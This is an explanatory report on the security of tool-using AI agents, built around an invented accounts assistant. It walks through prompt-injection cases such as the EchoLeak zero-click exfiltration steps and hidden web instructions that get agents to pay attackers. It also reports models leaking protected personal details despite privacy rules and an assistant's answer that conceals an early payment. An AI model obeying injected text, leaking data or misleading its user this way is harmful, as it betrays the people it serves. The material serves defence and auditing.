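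In their August 2026 study, the researchers gave five models an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked each model to call a tool that would draft a neutral product offer. The tool had fields for all four details, but the task required none of them. In most sessions, the context included a memo from an untrusted source that claimed, with varying force, that the details were compulsory. The researchers combined six levels of this pressure with four versions of the privacy rule and ran each combination once per model, for 120 sessions. They counted a session as a leak if at least one of the four details appeared in the tool call's arguments.

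The four middle columns give the number of leaks in six sessions.

| Model | No rule | Told to minimise data | Told not to send these four details | Told that this ban outranks any memo | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 18 of 24 (75.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 of 24 (45.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 of 24 (45.8%) |
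| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |

The models leaked profile details in half of all sessions, and in 40 of the 90 sessions where they had a privacy rule. When a model leaked anything, it leaked an average of 3.25 of the profile's four details. Under the strictest rule, neither DeepSeek model leaked anything, but the Claude models still leaked details in 8 of 18 sessions.

These numbers are too small to rank the models. Haiku's result also looks better than it should, because the researchers checked only the arguments that the software could extract, and it extracted them from only 14 of Haiku's 24 answers. Four sessions per model had empty fields and no memo, but there is no separate rate for them, so it's unclear how many leaks the memo caused. The software captured all the arguments locally, and no information reached an outside firm.

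The visible answers did not reliably show what the models had done. The two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without using the kind of language about exceptions that the researchers searched for, so a monitor that checked only for such language would have missed all 26.

Dong and colleagues propose using ordinary code to check the arguments of a tool call before the application sends them. Their monitor compares each value with a list of protected values and blocks any protected value that the rules don't allow for that purpose, recipient and field. In a test on 12 existing sessions, it blocked every forbidden call and let through the three permitted ones. This shows only that the monitor works as designed. It recognises exact copies and a few conversions that the developer has registered, so a model that wrote "early forties" instead of an exact age could get past it.

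### What comes back

A tool's results, including its easily overlooked error messages, can contain instructions or falsehoods, just as a supplier's email can. The MCP specification recommends passing a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct its request and try again. If PayBridge's server reports that Harlow's account number is out of date and supplies a new one, the model may use it. Watson and colleagues found that models accepted false corrections more often than any other kind of injection, and an error message is a natural place for one.

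A tool's definition can specify the format of its results, and the application can reject any result that doesn't fit. This would block a paragraph of instructions in a field meant for a number, but not a wrong account number, which has the same format as the right one.

### Why a manipulated call looks authorised

When a payment request reaches the bank, the bank checks the credential k and the requested action a, and proceeds if

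P(k, a) = permit.

Suppose the assistant uses Maria's own credential, and Harlow's email causes the model to pay an invoice early. Then k is Maria's credential and a is an ordinary payment to a known supplier, just as they would be if Maria had asked for the payment herself. No rule based only on k and a can distinguish the two cases, because they differ in whose words led to the request.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more destructive example. A developer asks an agent to summarise bug reports, one of which contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the developer's stored login keys, sends them to a stranger and deletes the project's history. Because the agent runs with the developer's own permissions, the computer treats each step as routine, and the logs show a series of apparently legitimate tool calls.

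Under MCP's July 2026 revision, each request now carries the name and version of the application that sent it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The application supplies these details itself, and they identify the program but not whose text influenced the model.

The credential also determines what a thief can do. Mittwald, a German web-hosting company, ran an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their accounts. In October 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in the server. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's account. The attacker didn't have to trick a model, and Mittwald hadn't built anything malicious. The attacker stole session tokens, which a service issues after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again. The tokens worked without a password or a second security check, and each carried all the customer's rights,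 including access to every project that customer could open. The attacker compromised 56 projects and went unnoticed for eight days.

An attacker who controls a server on the user's computer may not need a stolen token, because the server usually starts with the user's rights to files and programs. OX found that MCP's standard software for launching local servers runs whatever command is in the configuration, even if no server starts. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, Anthropic replied that this wasn't a valid vulnerability, because the user must approve the change to the configuration file. That is a fair answer if the user understands what the change does. But OX also reported that prompt injection could alter the configuration in several coding assistants without the user clicking anything. Most of those assistants' vendors treated this as a known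 issue.

### Fixing versions

A company can pin a tool to a version it has checked, so that updates don't install automatically. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have had their emails copied. But someone who first installed the package a few days after 17 September could have pinned the malicious version.

Pinning also delays repairs. *The Hacker News* article "Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials" (2026) describes a fault in the official Python software for MCP, which its developers fixed in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. A company that had pinned an earlier version would have kept the fault until someone reviewed the update, so the value of pinning depends on those reviews.

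If PayBridge runs the server on its own computers, the company has no copy of the code to pin. The application can store a fingerprint of each tool description and ask for approval again when a description changes. This would catch the currency converter's new instructions, but not a change to the code behind an unchanged description.

### Signing descriptions

A digital signature on a description shows that the holder of a particular key approved the text and that nobody has altered it since. The publisher of the fake postmark-mcp didn't have Postmark's key, so a signature could have exposed the impostor, but only if the user's software knew which key to expect.

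A valid signature can't show that the text is harmless, because a dishonest publisher can sign a poisoned description. The publisher of postmark-mcp, for example, could have signed version 1.0.16 as easily as the fifteen versions before it.

Individual calls can carry signatures too. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), proposes a system called AttestMCP. It signs each call with a code calculated from the message and a secret key, so that any later change is detectable. It also restricts each session to a table of permitted calls. Together with the thesis's other defences for MCP, it lowered the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4% on 847 test scenarios. Maloyan designed both the defences and the benchmark, and the combined figure doesn't show how much the signatures contributed. If Harlow's email has already misled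 the model, the system will still sign the wrong payment.

### Narrow credentials

A narrow credential permits only what the tool needs. The email search tool's credential could allow it to read messages but not send them, and the payment tool's could allow it to pay only registered suppliers, up to €2,000. These limits protect the company even if nobody detects the attack. Mittwald's attacker would have gained much less if the stolen tokens had covered only a single project.

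An MCP server may also list only the tools that the credential covers, so an assistant that connects with read-only access never receives a description of the payment function.

The limits have to match the harm they are meant to prevent. A cap of €2,000 per payment still allows ten payments of €1,900, or €19,000 in total, so the company also needs a daily limit. Some harm remains possible under any limit that leaves the tool useful. A tool that sends email must have permission to send email, and postmark-mcp needed no other permission to copy every message it handled. The order form likewise needs no special rights to disclose a colleague's back injury.

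### Separate identities for agents

The assistant could also have its own account at the bank instead of borrowing Maria's. The bank could then apply stricter rules to the assistant, such as requiring a person's approval for a new supplier, while Maria kept her normal rights.

This creates a different problem if the assistant works for the whole department and its account has everything that any of its users might need. An employee who isn't allowed to pay invoices could ask the assistant to do it. The assistant would again be a confused deputy, this time for someone inside the company. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, warns that shared tool servers are in this position, and advises them to check on every call who is asking. For an action a that Maria requests, both of these should hold:

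P(agent, a) = permit and P(Maria, a) = permit.

The server must get Maria's identity from the application's login system, because the model could supply the wrong name. If a tool returns a reference number, such as an order number, and the model later sends it back, the server can use it to find the order but must still check that Maria is allowed to change it.

Separate identities don't distinguish the payment that Harlow's email caused from one that Maria wanted if both are within the assistant's limits. How much they reduce harm in practice is also uncertain. Chen, Wang and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, and found the research much stronger on attacks than on deployment controls or withdrawing permissions.

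A separate identity does make permissions easier to withdraw. If the assistant misbehaves, the company can cancel its credential without interrupting Maria's work. After the breach, Mittwald revoked all its tokens and blocked customers from logging in to their control panel for about two days.

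## Whether the risk lies in inputs and connections rather than outputs

After paying Harlow early, the assistant tells Maria, "I've paid Harlow Paper's March invoice." The sentence is true but doesn't reveal that the payment was early. A filter that checked every answer before Maria saw it would approve this one, and by then the assistant would already have sent the money.

Cases like this lie behind the claim that the risk in generative AI systems is in their inputs and connections, and not in their outputs. The claim combines three statements:

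- An attacker gains influence through an input.
- Connections, meaning the data and tools that the model can reach, decide how far that influence extends.
- A check on the final answer comes too late or looks at the wrong thing.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. Natanzi and Tang draw on a catalogue of known weaknesses to argue that most are upstream, but a catalogue can't show which weaknesses cause the most harm. Testing their claim requires real cases and incident counts.

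### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in it, which they named EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how an attacker with no account could have used it to take data out of a company with a single email. In outline, the attack went like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions, worded as if for the employee.
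2. Microsoft's injection classifier fails to recognise them.
3. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and the search puts the email into the context beside internal documents.
4. The model follows the instructions and writes private information from its context into a web address in its answer.
5. The software that removes outside links from answers misses this one.
6. The address is that of an image, so the employee's software requests it automatically, and the request carries the information to the attacker.

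The employee doesn't have to click on anything, which is why reports call EchoLeak a zero-click attack.

The early steps fit the claim well. The attacker supplied only an input, and the damage depended on what else the search could reach. If Copilot had been able to read only public web pages, the attacker could have stolen nothing of value with the same email. The last two steps fit less well, because they happened in the answer, where Microsoft already had a check that should have stopped the attack.

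Aim Labs demonstrated the attack against the real product. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious exploitation. In Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft says more firmly that no bad actor reached sensitive user data. Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. So when the subtitle of Reddy and Gujral's study calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, it refers to the product attacked rather than to actual victims. The assurances that no one was harmed come mostly from Microsoft, though, and an attack of this kind might leave few recognisable records.

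### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, attributes EchoLeak to what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He notes that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. Those attacks usually required the user to click a link, but EchoLeak used an image that required no click.

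Write P, U and E for the three conditions. An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data only if

P ∧ U ∧ E

holds, where ∧ means "and". Making any one of them false prevents the theft.

The accounts assistant meets all three. It can read invoices and bank details, it reads suppliers' emails, and its payment function has a note field that the recipient can see. Without the private data, an attacker who controlled the assistant would find nothing worth stealing. If the company removed the emails and all other outside text, the attacker could not give the assistant instructions. With no note field or other way to send data out, the assistant might still obey an instruction to collect every supplier's bank details, but they would appear only on Maria's screen.

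The removal has to be complete. Microsoft had tried to block one route out of the system by stripping links from answers, but the software didn't recognise one form of link, and that was enough to reopen the route.

Other harms need different combinations, as these examples from the accounts department show.

| Harm | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's email gets the assistant to reveal a competitor's prices | Needed | Needed | Needed |
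| The assistant mentions a colleague's back injury on an order form | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| A supplier's email gets its invoice paid early | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| A planted passage gives Maria the wrong payment date | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| The model invents an invoice number | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

In the third row, the assistant needs a payment function, but that function need only accept a supplier and an amount, which makes it hard for an attacker to extract much information through it. A company could therefore break the trifecta, prevent all data theft by injection, and still lose money to Harlow's emails. The case in the last row requires no connection until a person or software acts on the number.

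### What counts as an incident

EchoLeak shows that an attack through inputs and connections is possible in a major product, but not how common such attacks are compared with other failures. The best-known attempt at a ranking is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. For the latest edition, OWASP (2026) drew on hundreds of experts and, for the first time, on a large collection of incidents.

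The collection holds 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that the practitioners' vote still carries 75% of the weight, and the incidents 25%. If both are put on a scale from 0 to 100, that amounts to

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

Practitioners' votes contribute up to 75 points to a risk's score, and incident data up to 25. OWASP's project leads chose this balance so that one noisy year of data couldn't overturn the practitioners' judgement. As a result, the final ranking mainly measures what practitioners believe.

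DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes how OWASP arranges the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring holds the entry points, the middle ring holds weaknesses that amplify an attack, and the centre holds the final harms.

| Ring | Risk | Rank in 2026 | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry points | Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| | Supply chain | 4 | 3 |
| | Data and model poisoning | 5 | 4 |
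| Amplifiers | Excessive agency | 3 | 6 |
| | Hidden context exposure | 8 | 7 |
| | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 | 8 |
| | Improper output handling | 10 | 5 |
| Harms | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| | Unbounded consumption | 6 | 10 |
| | Misinformation | 7 | 9 |

OWASP's ring diagram closely matches the claim that the risk lies in inputs and connections rather than outputs, since it shows influence entering at the edge and connections carrying it inwards. But the rings are OWASP's model of how attacks spread, so they aren't evidence that attacks spread this way.

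The data most strongly support the claim that risk lies in connections. Excessive agency means that a system has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires. For example, an assistant that only needs to read a mailbox may also be able to send from it. Excessive agency rose three places in the ranking because voters saw it as a source of current damage and the incidents supported that view. Larry Maccherone, a software founder quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, disputes the ranking. He argues that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting it could leave companies less secure. His argument concerns the remedy and doesn't contradict the evidence from the incidents.

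The statement about inputs has much weaker support. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. If OWASP counted each incident once, and at least ten other categories had as many incidents as prompt injection, then prompt injection accounts for at most 603 of the 6,639 incidents (6,639 ÷ 11, or 9%), and possibly far fewer.

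"Incident" also has a loose meaning here. OWASP's records come from a database of harms caused by AI and from public vulnerability databases, which list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak has a vulnerability database entry, CVE-2025-32711, but no known victims. A flaw that attackers used against thousands of companies might also have only one entry.

The collection of incidents also doesn't show how many applications had none, so researchers can't use it to estimate how widespread a weakness is. They can use OWASP's older list for web applications that way because, according to Respan (2026), it draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications.

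### Three explanations for a low count

Leaving aside flaws that nobody exploited, the number of injections in the public record is

N = a × s × r,

where a is the number of attempts, s is the share that succeed, and r is the share of successes that someone recognises as injections and reports. A million attempts with s = 0.1% and r = 10% would produce 100 recorded incidents. So would 1,000 attempts with s = 10% and r = 100%. The first world has a thousand successful attacks and the second has a hundred, and the record looks the same in both.

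OWASP's explanation is that s is small, which it calls a defence effect. Teams fight injection so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", so the count understates the danger. If practitioners have overrated the threat, it is probably because a is small or because successful attacks do little damage. If the causes of incidents go unrecorded, r is small.

EchoLeak partly fits the defence explanation. The classifier and the link filter both failed, but researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it before any known misuse, which is also a kind of defence.

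The defence explanation doesn't easily account for the second entry on the list. Companies work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, and did so for decades before language models existed. Yet such leaks are common enough to rank high in both the record and the vote. Heavy defence doesn't always keep a category out of the databases, so OWASP would need to explain why it does so for injection.

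Laboratory results don't support the explanation much either, since attackers who could adapt beat most of the published defences they faced. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10, told ReversingLabs that injection techniques are improving faster than models learn to detect them. If he is right, the models' own resistance is unlikely to explain the low count. Limits on what a manipulated model can do might explain more of it, because they can stop an injection from causing a reportable loss.

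Several commentators treat the explanation as established. Invicti, which sells security testing, says the low count reflects spending on defences and is a sign that they work. But a high count would have confirmed that injection is dangerous, so by this reasoning no count could have lowered its rank. A test of the explanation would compare companies with strong and weak defences, or compare the number of attempts that filters blocked with the number that got through.

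### Injections on the open web

Whether practitioners overrate the threat depends largely on how many people attempt such attacks, and attackers have at least begun. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found two live campaigns on the web. The same magazine had earlier covered the discovery of ten injections in the wild.

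In both of Zscaler's cases, the attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their sites. They hid the instructions from human visitors, either off the edge of the screen or in data that describes the page to machines.

The first site posed as documentation for a Python library. It told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. It tried the same fraud on human developers. The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first.

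These findings show that someone published the text. To test whether it could work, Zscaler built its own agent and ran it on the sites with 26 models. Four (15%) made the payment. On the second site, two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. None of the 26 did so when given the genuine site for comparison. Access to a reliable record helped here, as it did when Kwon's agents could consult a staff directory.

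Zscaler's agent made the payments in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, so they don't show that any real user lost money. The 15% is a share of models, and some models handle far more traffic than others. An agent also has to reach the page before the text can affect the agent's behavior, and it may not have a wallet to pay from.

| Stage | What Zscaler's work shows |
|---|---|
| Hostile text is on the web | Two live campaigns |
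| An agent finds it in ordinary use | Attackers tried to make this likely; no rate |
| A model follows it | 4 of 26 models in the first test, and 2 of 26 in the second without a reference |
| Someone suffers a loss | Not tested |

Two campaigns are too few to estimate how common such campaigns are. They could be most of those that exist, or a small fraction that one company happened to notice. The $3 price suggests a fraud that relies on many small payments that nobody checks, and its victims might never report it.

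The strongest argument that the threat has so far been small rests more on the limits of earlier systems than on the attackers. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that in 2024 most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or tools that performed a single step, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. A manipulated chatbot mostly produced embarrassing text, which few people would have reported. The incident record therefore partly reflects systems that held little worth stealing and could not make payments. Practitioners may have overestimated injection as a cause of past losses and still be right about the risk to the systems they now run.

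### Causes filed under their effects

OWASP's rings mix causes with effects, so an injection can easily go uncounted. Suppose Harlow's email gets the assistant to reveal a competitor's prices. This is a prompt injection at the edge of the diagram, perhaps excessive agency in the middle, and sensitive information disclosure at the centre. If the incident can have only one label, the label will probably describe what the company noticed, which is usually the leak.

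This could happen without anyone making a mistake. According to Respan's summary, OWASP's entry on excessive agency covers damaging actions regardless of why the model misbehaved. An early payment to Harlow would therefore belong there even if investigators had never found the email. Wilson says the project used automated classifiers to read and sort the records. A classifier can't identify a cause that the record omits.

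The ranking offers some evidence for this explanation. If databases mostly record effects, the harms in the centre ring should be common in the incident data, and the entry points should be rarer. Sensitive information disclosure and misinformation, which are in the centre ring, rank high on incidents, while prompt injection, an entry point, ranks low. This fits the expected pattern, though it covers only three categories.

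OWASP couldn't classify another 1,075 records, which is more than the maximum of 603 injections among the classified ones. Nothing suggests that most of the unclassified records were injections, but classifying them could change the ranking considerably.

Some injections probably never reach a vulnerability database. OpenAI, for instance, didn't class the false memories that Rehberger planted in ChatGPT as a security vulnerability. A vendor that makes this choice may never issue the public notices that these databases collect.

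On the other hand, people who find a flaw usually know its cause. Microsoft called EchoLeak "AI command injection" in its advisory, so a classifier is unlikely to get the cause wrong. Missing causes should therefore be a bigger problem in the database of harms, where someone may know only that an assistant gave a wrong answer or deleted a file. The size of the effect depends on how many of the 6,639 incidents came from each kind of source.

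Of the three explanations, this one has the most direct support from the way OWASP built its list, while the defence explanation still lacks the figures needed to back it up. All three can be partly true, because N is a product and any of its factors can be small. Researchers could estimate r by sampling leaks and wrong answers and searching the full context of each for injected text, if that context was saved.

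### Wrong answers without an attacker

Misinformation raises a different problem for the claim. OWASP uses the word for output that is wrong or misleading but credible enough to influence a person or another program. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, the widest gap between the two rankings of any entry on the list. It ended up seventh because the vote counts for three times as much as the incident record.

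Without a count of cases for each cause, the high rank of misinformation doesn't show whether the risk lies in inputs or outputs. Infosecurity Magazine lists hallucinations (in which a model makes something up), ambiguous prompts and biased data as causes. An ambiguous prompt is an upstream fault, as is an outdated policy in the document store, but a hallucination can occur even when every input is correct.

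In the RAGStress tests, models made very few mistakes when they had good documents. Inputs mattered more than invention in these tests, but the good documents contained the answers, so the models had little opportunity to make things up.

The incident record supports the claim that risk lies in connections, even when no input was at fault. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reviews a company's code and files reports about anything broken. If the model invents a serious flaw and files an urgent report, an engineer may spend three hours looking for something that doesn't exist. The same invention in a chat window would have wasted only a few minutes of the developer's time, because the assistant could not have written to the reporting system.

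This example also shows why it is hard to separate inputs from outputs. The false report is one model's output, but it becomes a second agent's input if that agent reads it and starts changing the code. Respan similarly notes that in agents, a wrong answer often turns into a wrong action several steps later. What looks like a faulty input at the step where harm occurred may be the output of an earlier step.

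### The case for checking outputs

The statement about final answers is true of Maria's invoice, because the payment came before the answer. It is also true of unbounded consumption, where the answer may be good. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can set off dozens or hundreds of background operations. An attacker or an agent stuck in a loop can therefore run up an enormous bill, and a filter on the answer would not detect the problem.

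But outputs also include the model's requests to use tools, so the application can check the request to pay Harlow before any money moves. OWASP's entry on sensitive information lists several other places where data can escape, including tool arguments, logs and the time a response takes. Respan's summary recommends applying the same rules to each of them as to the final answer. If all of these count as outputs, an output check comes too late only if the developer puts it in the wrong place.

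EchoLeak supports this, because the attack needed the answer to contain a web address and the employee's software to load it. If the software had refused to load any image from an answer, the email could still have misled the model, but the data would not have left by that route. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth on OWASP's list, even though OWASP extended the category to cover software that automatically fetches links in a model's output. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created one of OWASP's tools, warned in ReversingLabs' article that the category fell because other risks have become more urgent, and that this doesn't mean outputs have become safe.

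A single output check can also cover many inputs. The accounts assistant takes in text from suppliers, colleagues, tools and its own memory, and an attacker can choose among them, but the assistant can move money only through the payment function. A check on that function covers a false account number from any of these sources, as well as one the model made up when no input contained anything suspicious.

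This check requires something reliable to compare the output with, such as the company's own record of suppliers' account numbers. The company has no similar record of when Maria wanted Harlow's invoice paid, so an early payment to the right account would still pass the check.

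## Why ordinary audit trails miss the cause

An audit trail is a set of records that shows who did what, when and under what authority. Companies kept such records long before they used language models, and they will check them when an agent pays the wrong account. The records usually show who paid, how much and when, but often not why the agent chose that account.

### What a log entry leaves to the code

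A basic log entry records an identity, an action, an object and a time, such as "Maria, paid, invoice 2207, 3 June 09:11", but not the reason for the action. Logs of ordinary software rarely have to include it, because an investigator can find the reason in the program.

Suppose the company used a simple payment program that looks up each supplier's account number in a register. The investigator opens the code, finds the line that fetches the number and checks what the register held on 3 June. In symbols,

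action = f(x),

where f is the program and x is the data it uses. Bad data can mislead an ordinary program too, but anyone who can read f knows which few items of x could have affected the account number.

The accounts assistant instead draws its action from

P(action | C),

where C is the whole context. The application's code explains how it assembled C and how it sent the payment request, but not why the model filled in one account number instead of another. Any of several thousand words in C could have made the difference. Chen and colleagues, in *Clawed and Dangerous*, count this among the assumptions of conventional security that agents break. Part of an agent's control flow takes shape only while it runs, under the influence of text from outside.

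### A payment to the wrong account

In this invented case, a colleague of Maria's pastes another firm's account number into Harlow Paper's row on the "Supplier contacts" page in the document store on 2 June. The next morning, Maria asks the assistant to pay Harlow's invoice for €1,840. The search retrieves the page, the model uses the number on it, and the payment function, which accepts any account, sends the money. The colleague notices the mistake on 4 June and corrects the page. Harlow phones on 24 June to ask for its money.

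The company has six logs to work with.

| Log | What it holds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Maria logged in at 08:56 from her usual computer | Whether she asked for this payment |
| Application | Her session with the assistant ran from 09:09 to 09:11 without errors | What text the model received |
| Retrieval | The search returned passages from "Invoice approval" and "Supplier contacts" | What those passages contained that morning |
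| Model | A request of 6,214 tokens produced a reply of 71 | Which words led to the account number |
| Tool | The payment function received Harlow's name, an account number and €1,840, and reported success | Where the account number came from |
| Bank | Maria's credential authorised €1,840 to that account | Whether Maria or the assistant chose the account |

Every entry is accurate, and every step was within someone's permissions. But the same six logs could also have resulted if an impostor had emailed a false account number, an old number had survived in the assistant's memory, the model had miscopied a correct number, or Maria had typed the wrong one herself. The company needs to know what happened so that it can warn the bank if it was fraud, delete the memory if it was stale, or control the page better if someone made a pasting mistake.

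Commercial logs can be more detailed. Microsoft documents an audit record for its Copilot products that includes the user, the time, the application, the model's name and version, and references to the files that Copilot read, created or changed. This record would show the investigator that Copilot had opened "Supplier contacts". The commonly used fields give a file's name, address and sensitivity label, but not the passage Copilot read or the file's version. They include ID numbers for the user's prompt and the response, but not the text of either.

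According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, Microsoft fixed a fault in 2025 that had left some of the files Copilot used out of its audit records. The article also describes separate compliance records, which hold the conversation and list the files consulted. Having both kinds of record helps a company a great deal, but it still needs to find out what the file contained on 3 June.

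### Where the evidence goes missing

Applications often assemble the context, send it to the model and then discard it. Saving only Maria's message and the assistant's answer leaves out most of what the model received. In a long session, the application may also have replaced earlier steps with a summary, so even a complete transcript can differ from the model's input at the time of the payment.

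The documents may also have changed since the model retrieved them. On 24 June, the investigator follows the retrieval log to "Supplier contacts", finds the correct account number and reasonably but wrongly concludes that the page wasn't the cause. A version history would help if the store keeps one and the investigator thinks to check it, but it might still not match what the model received, because the search index can lag behind the store.

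The investigator could also repeat Maria's request. For a fair test, they need to know which model, system prompt and tool descriptions were in use on 3 June. The developer may have edited the prompt since, and a model supplier may have put a newer model behind the same name. Even if nothing has changed, the result may differ because the model's output is partly random. If the original context leads to the wrong account in 20% of runs, three repeats will all avoid the error about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

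The bank's record names Maria because the assistant used her credential, so she may have to show that she didn't choose the account herself. A separate identity for the assistant would show that it chose the account, but not why. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility as a chain that can run from the user through the agent, a skill and a tool to an outside service. A log that records only who made the last call leaves out the rest of this chain.

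Finally, the six systems may have no identifier in common. The investigator then has to match their entries by time, which is unreliable if the assistant handled a dozen requests in those two minutes. The application can easily fix this by creating one number for each run and attaching it to every search, model request and tool call. The bank won't add a field to its database for one customer, but the application can put the number in the payment reference.

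### What an audit has to establish

In April 2026, Nian and colleagues distinguished auditing, which is reconstructing what a system did, from auditability, the property that makes this reconstruction possible. They argue that nobody can hold an agent system to account without auditability, which they divide into five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question for the auditor | What Harlow's payment requires |
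|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The full arguments and result of the call, and not just "payment made" |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any blocked attempts, retries and approvals before the payment |
| Policy checkability | Is it possible to decide whether the action broke a rule? | Every field that the payment rules refer to |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from Maria to the bank |
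| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

"Context" in the second row means the phases of the run, not the text the model received. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that drafts an email, rewrites it after a policy check blocks it, and then gets a person's approval. In a log with only the final email, this would look like an ordinary message. The text the model received could fall under the first dimension, since a search is an action and the passages it returns are its result. But a log can contain all of these results without showing which ones a later step relied on.

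The dimension of policy checkability has a simple formal basis. If π is a rule and L is the record, checking the rule has three possible outcomes:

π(L) ∈ {comply, violate, ⊥},

where ⊥ means that the record can't decide the question. Suppose the company's rule is that nobody may pay a changed account number until someone has phoned the supplier. If none of the logs has a field for that phone call, the result is ⊥ for every such payment, however many other details the logs contain. A developer therefore has to start from the company's rules when deciding what to record. The result covers only rules that a machine can check. "Don't disclose anything that could identify a customer" remains an open problem.

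Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results, all from tools that members of their team built.

The first is a scan of the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them (44%) as critical and placed only 134 of the 617 in its highest confidence tier. Nearly two-thirds of the findings concerned tool functions that accept whatever the model supplies without checking it. Nian and colleagues treat the number of findings as a lower bound on the auditability problem, arguing that an insecure system is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That is plausible, but the scan didn't examine the projects' logs, and a project with many findings could still have good logs.

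A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules, and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also writes a signed record of the tool's name, arguments, output, time and the decision. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and less than 24 milliseconds in 99% of cases. A model usually takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so users wouldn't notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

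Recording every tool call is evidently practical. For Harlow's payment, though, the fields Aegis records would include the wrong account number and the decision to allow the payment, but not the page the number came from.

The third set tests what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Each agent in a multi-agent system slightly alters its choice of words in a statistical pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a combined text. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, correct attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for rival methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the lower result is hard to interpret unless the measure is stricter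 than simple accuracy, and the rival methods' scores suggest that it is because they are well below chance.

This method has to be in place before anything goes wrong, and it identifies the author of a text, not the reason for an action. The accounts department has only one assistant, so the department would learn nothing new about Harlow's payment.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully audited any deployed system. Their evidence shows that parts of such an audit are feasible, but independent teams have yet to replicate their results.

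### Sealed records

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has rewritten the log. An administrator who made a mistake, or an intruder with the administrator's password, can edit an ordinary database table unnoticed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype from September that makes such changes detectable.

It relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text, and changing even one letter of the text produces a different one. Each log entry eᵢ includes the hash of the entry before it:

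prevᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁).

If someone alters the entry for Harlow's payment, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Correcting that copy changes the next entry's hash, so they would have to rewrite every later entry. The recorder also seals each batch of 100 entries with a combined hash and publishes it on a public blockchain, so the company can't later produce a different but internally consistent history.

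Bindschaedler and colleagues tried each kind of tampering at ten places in a log of 10,000 simulated events. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against. Sealing the batches exposed those changes too, and publishing the hashes exposed every substituted history.

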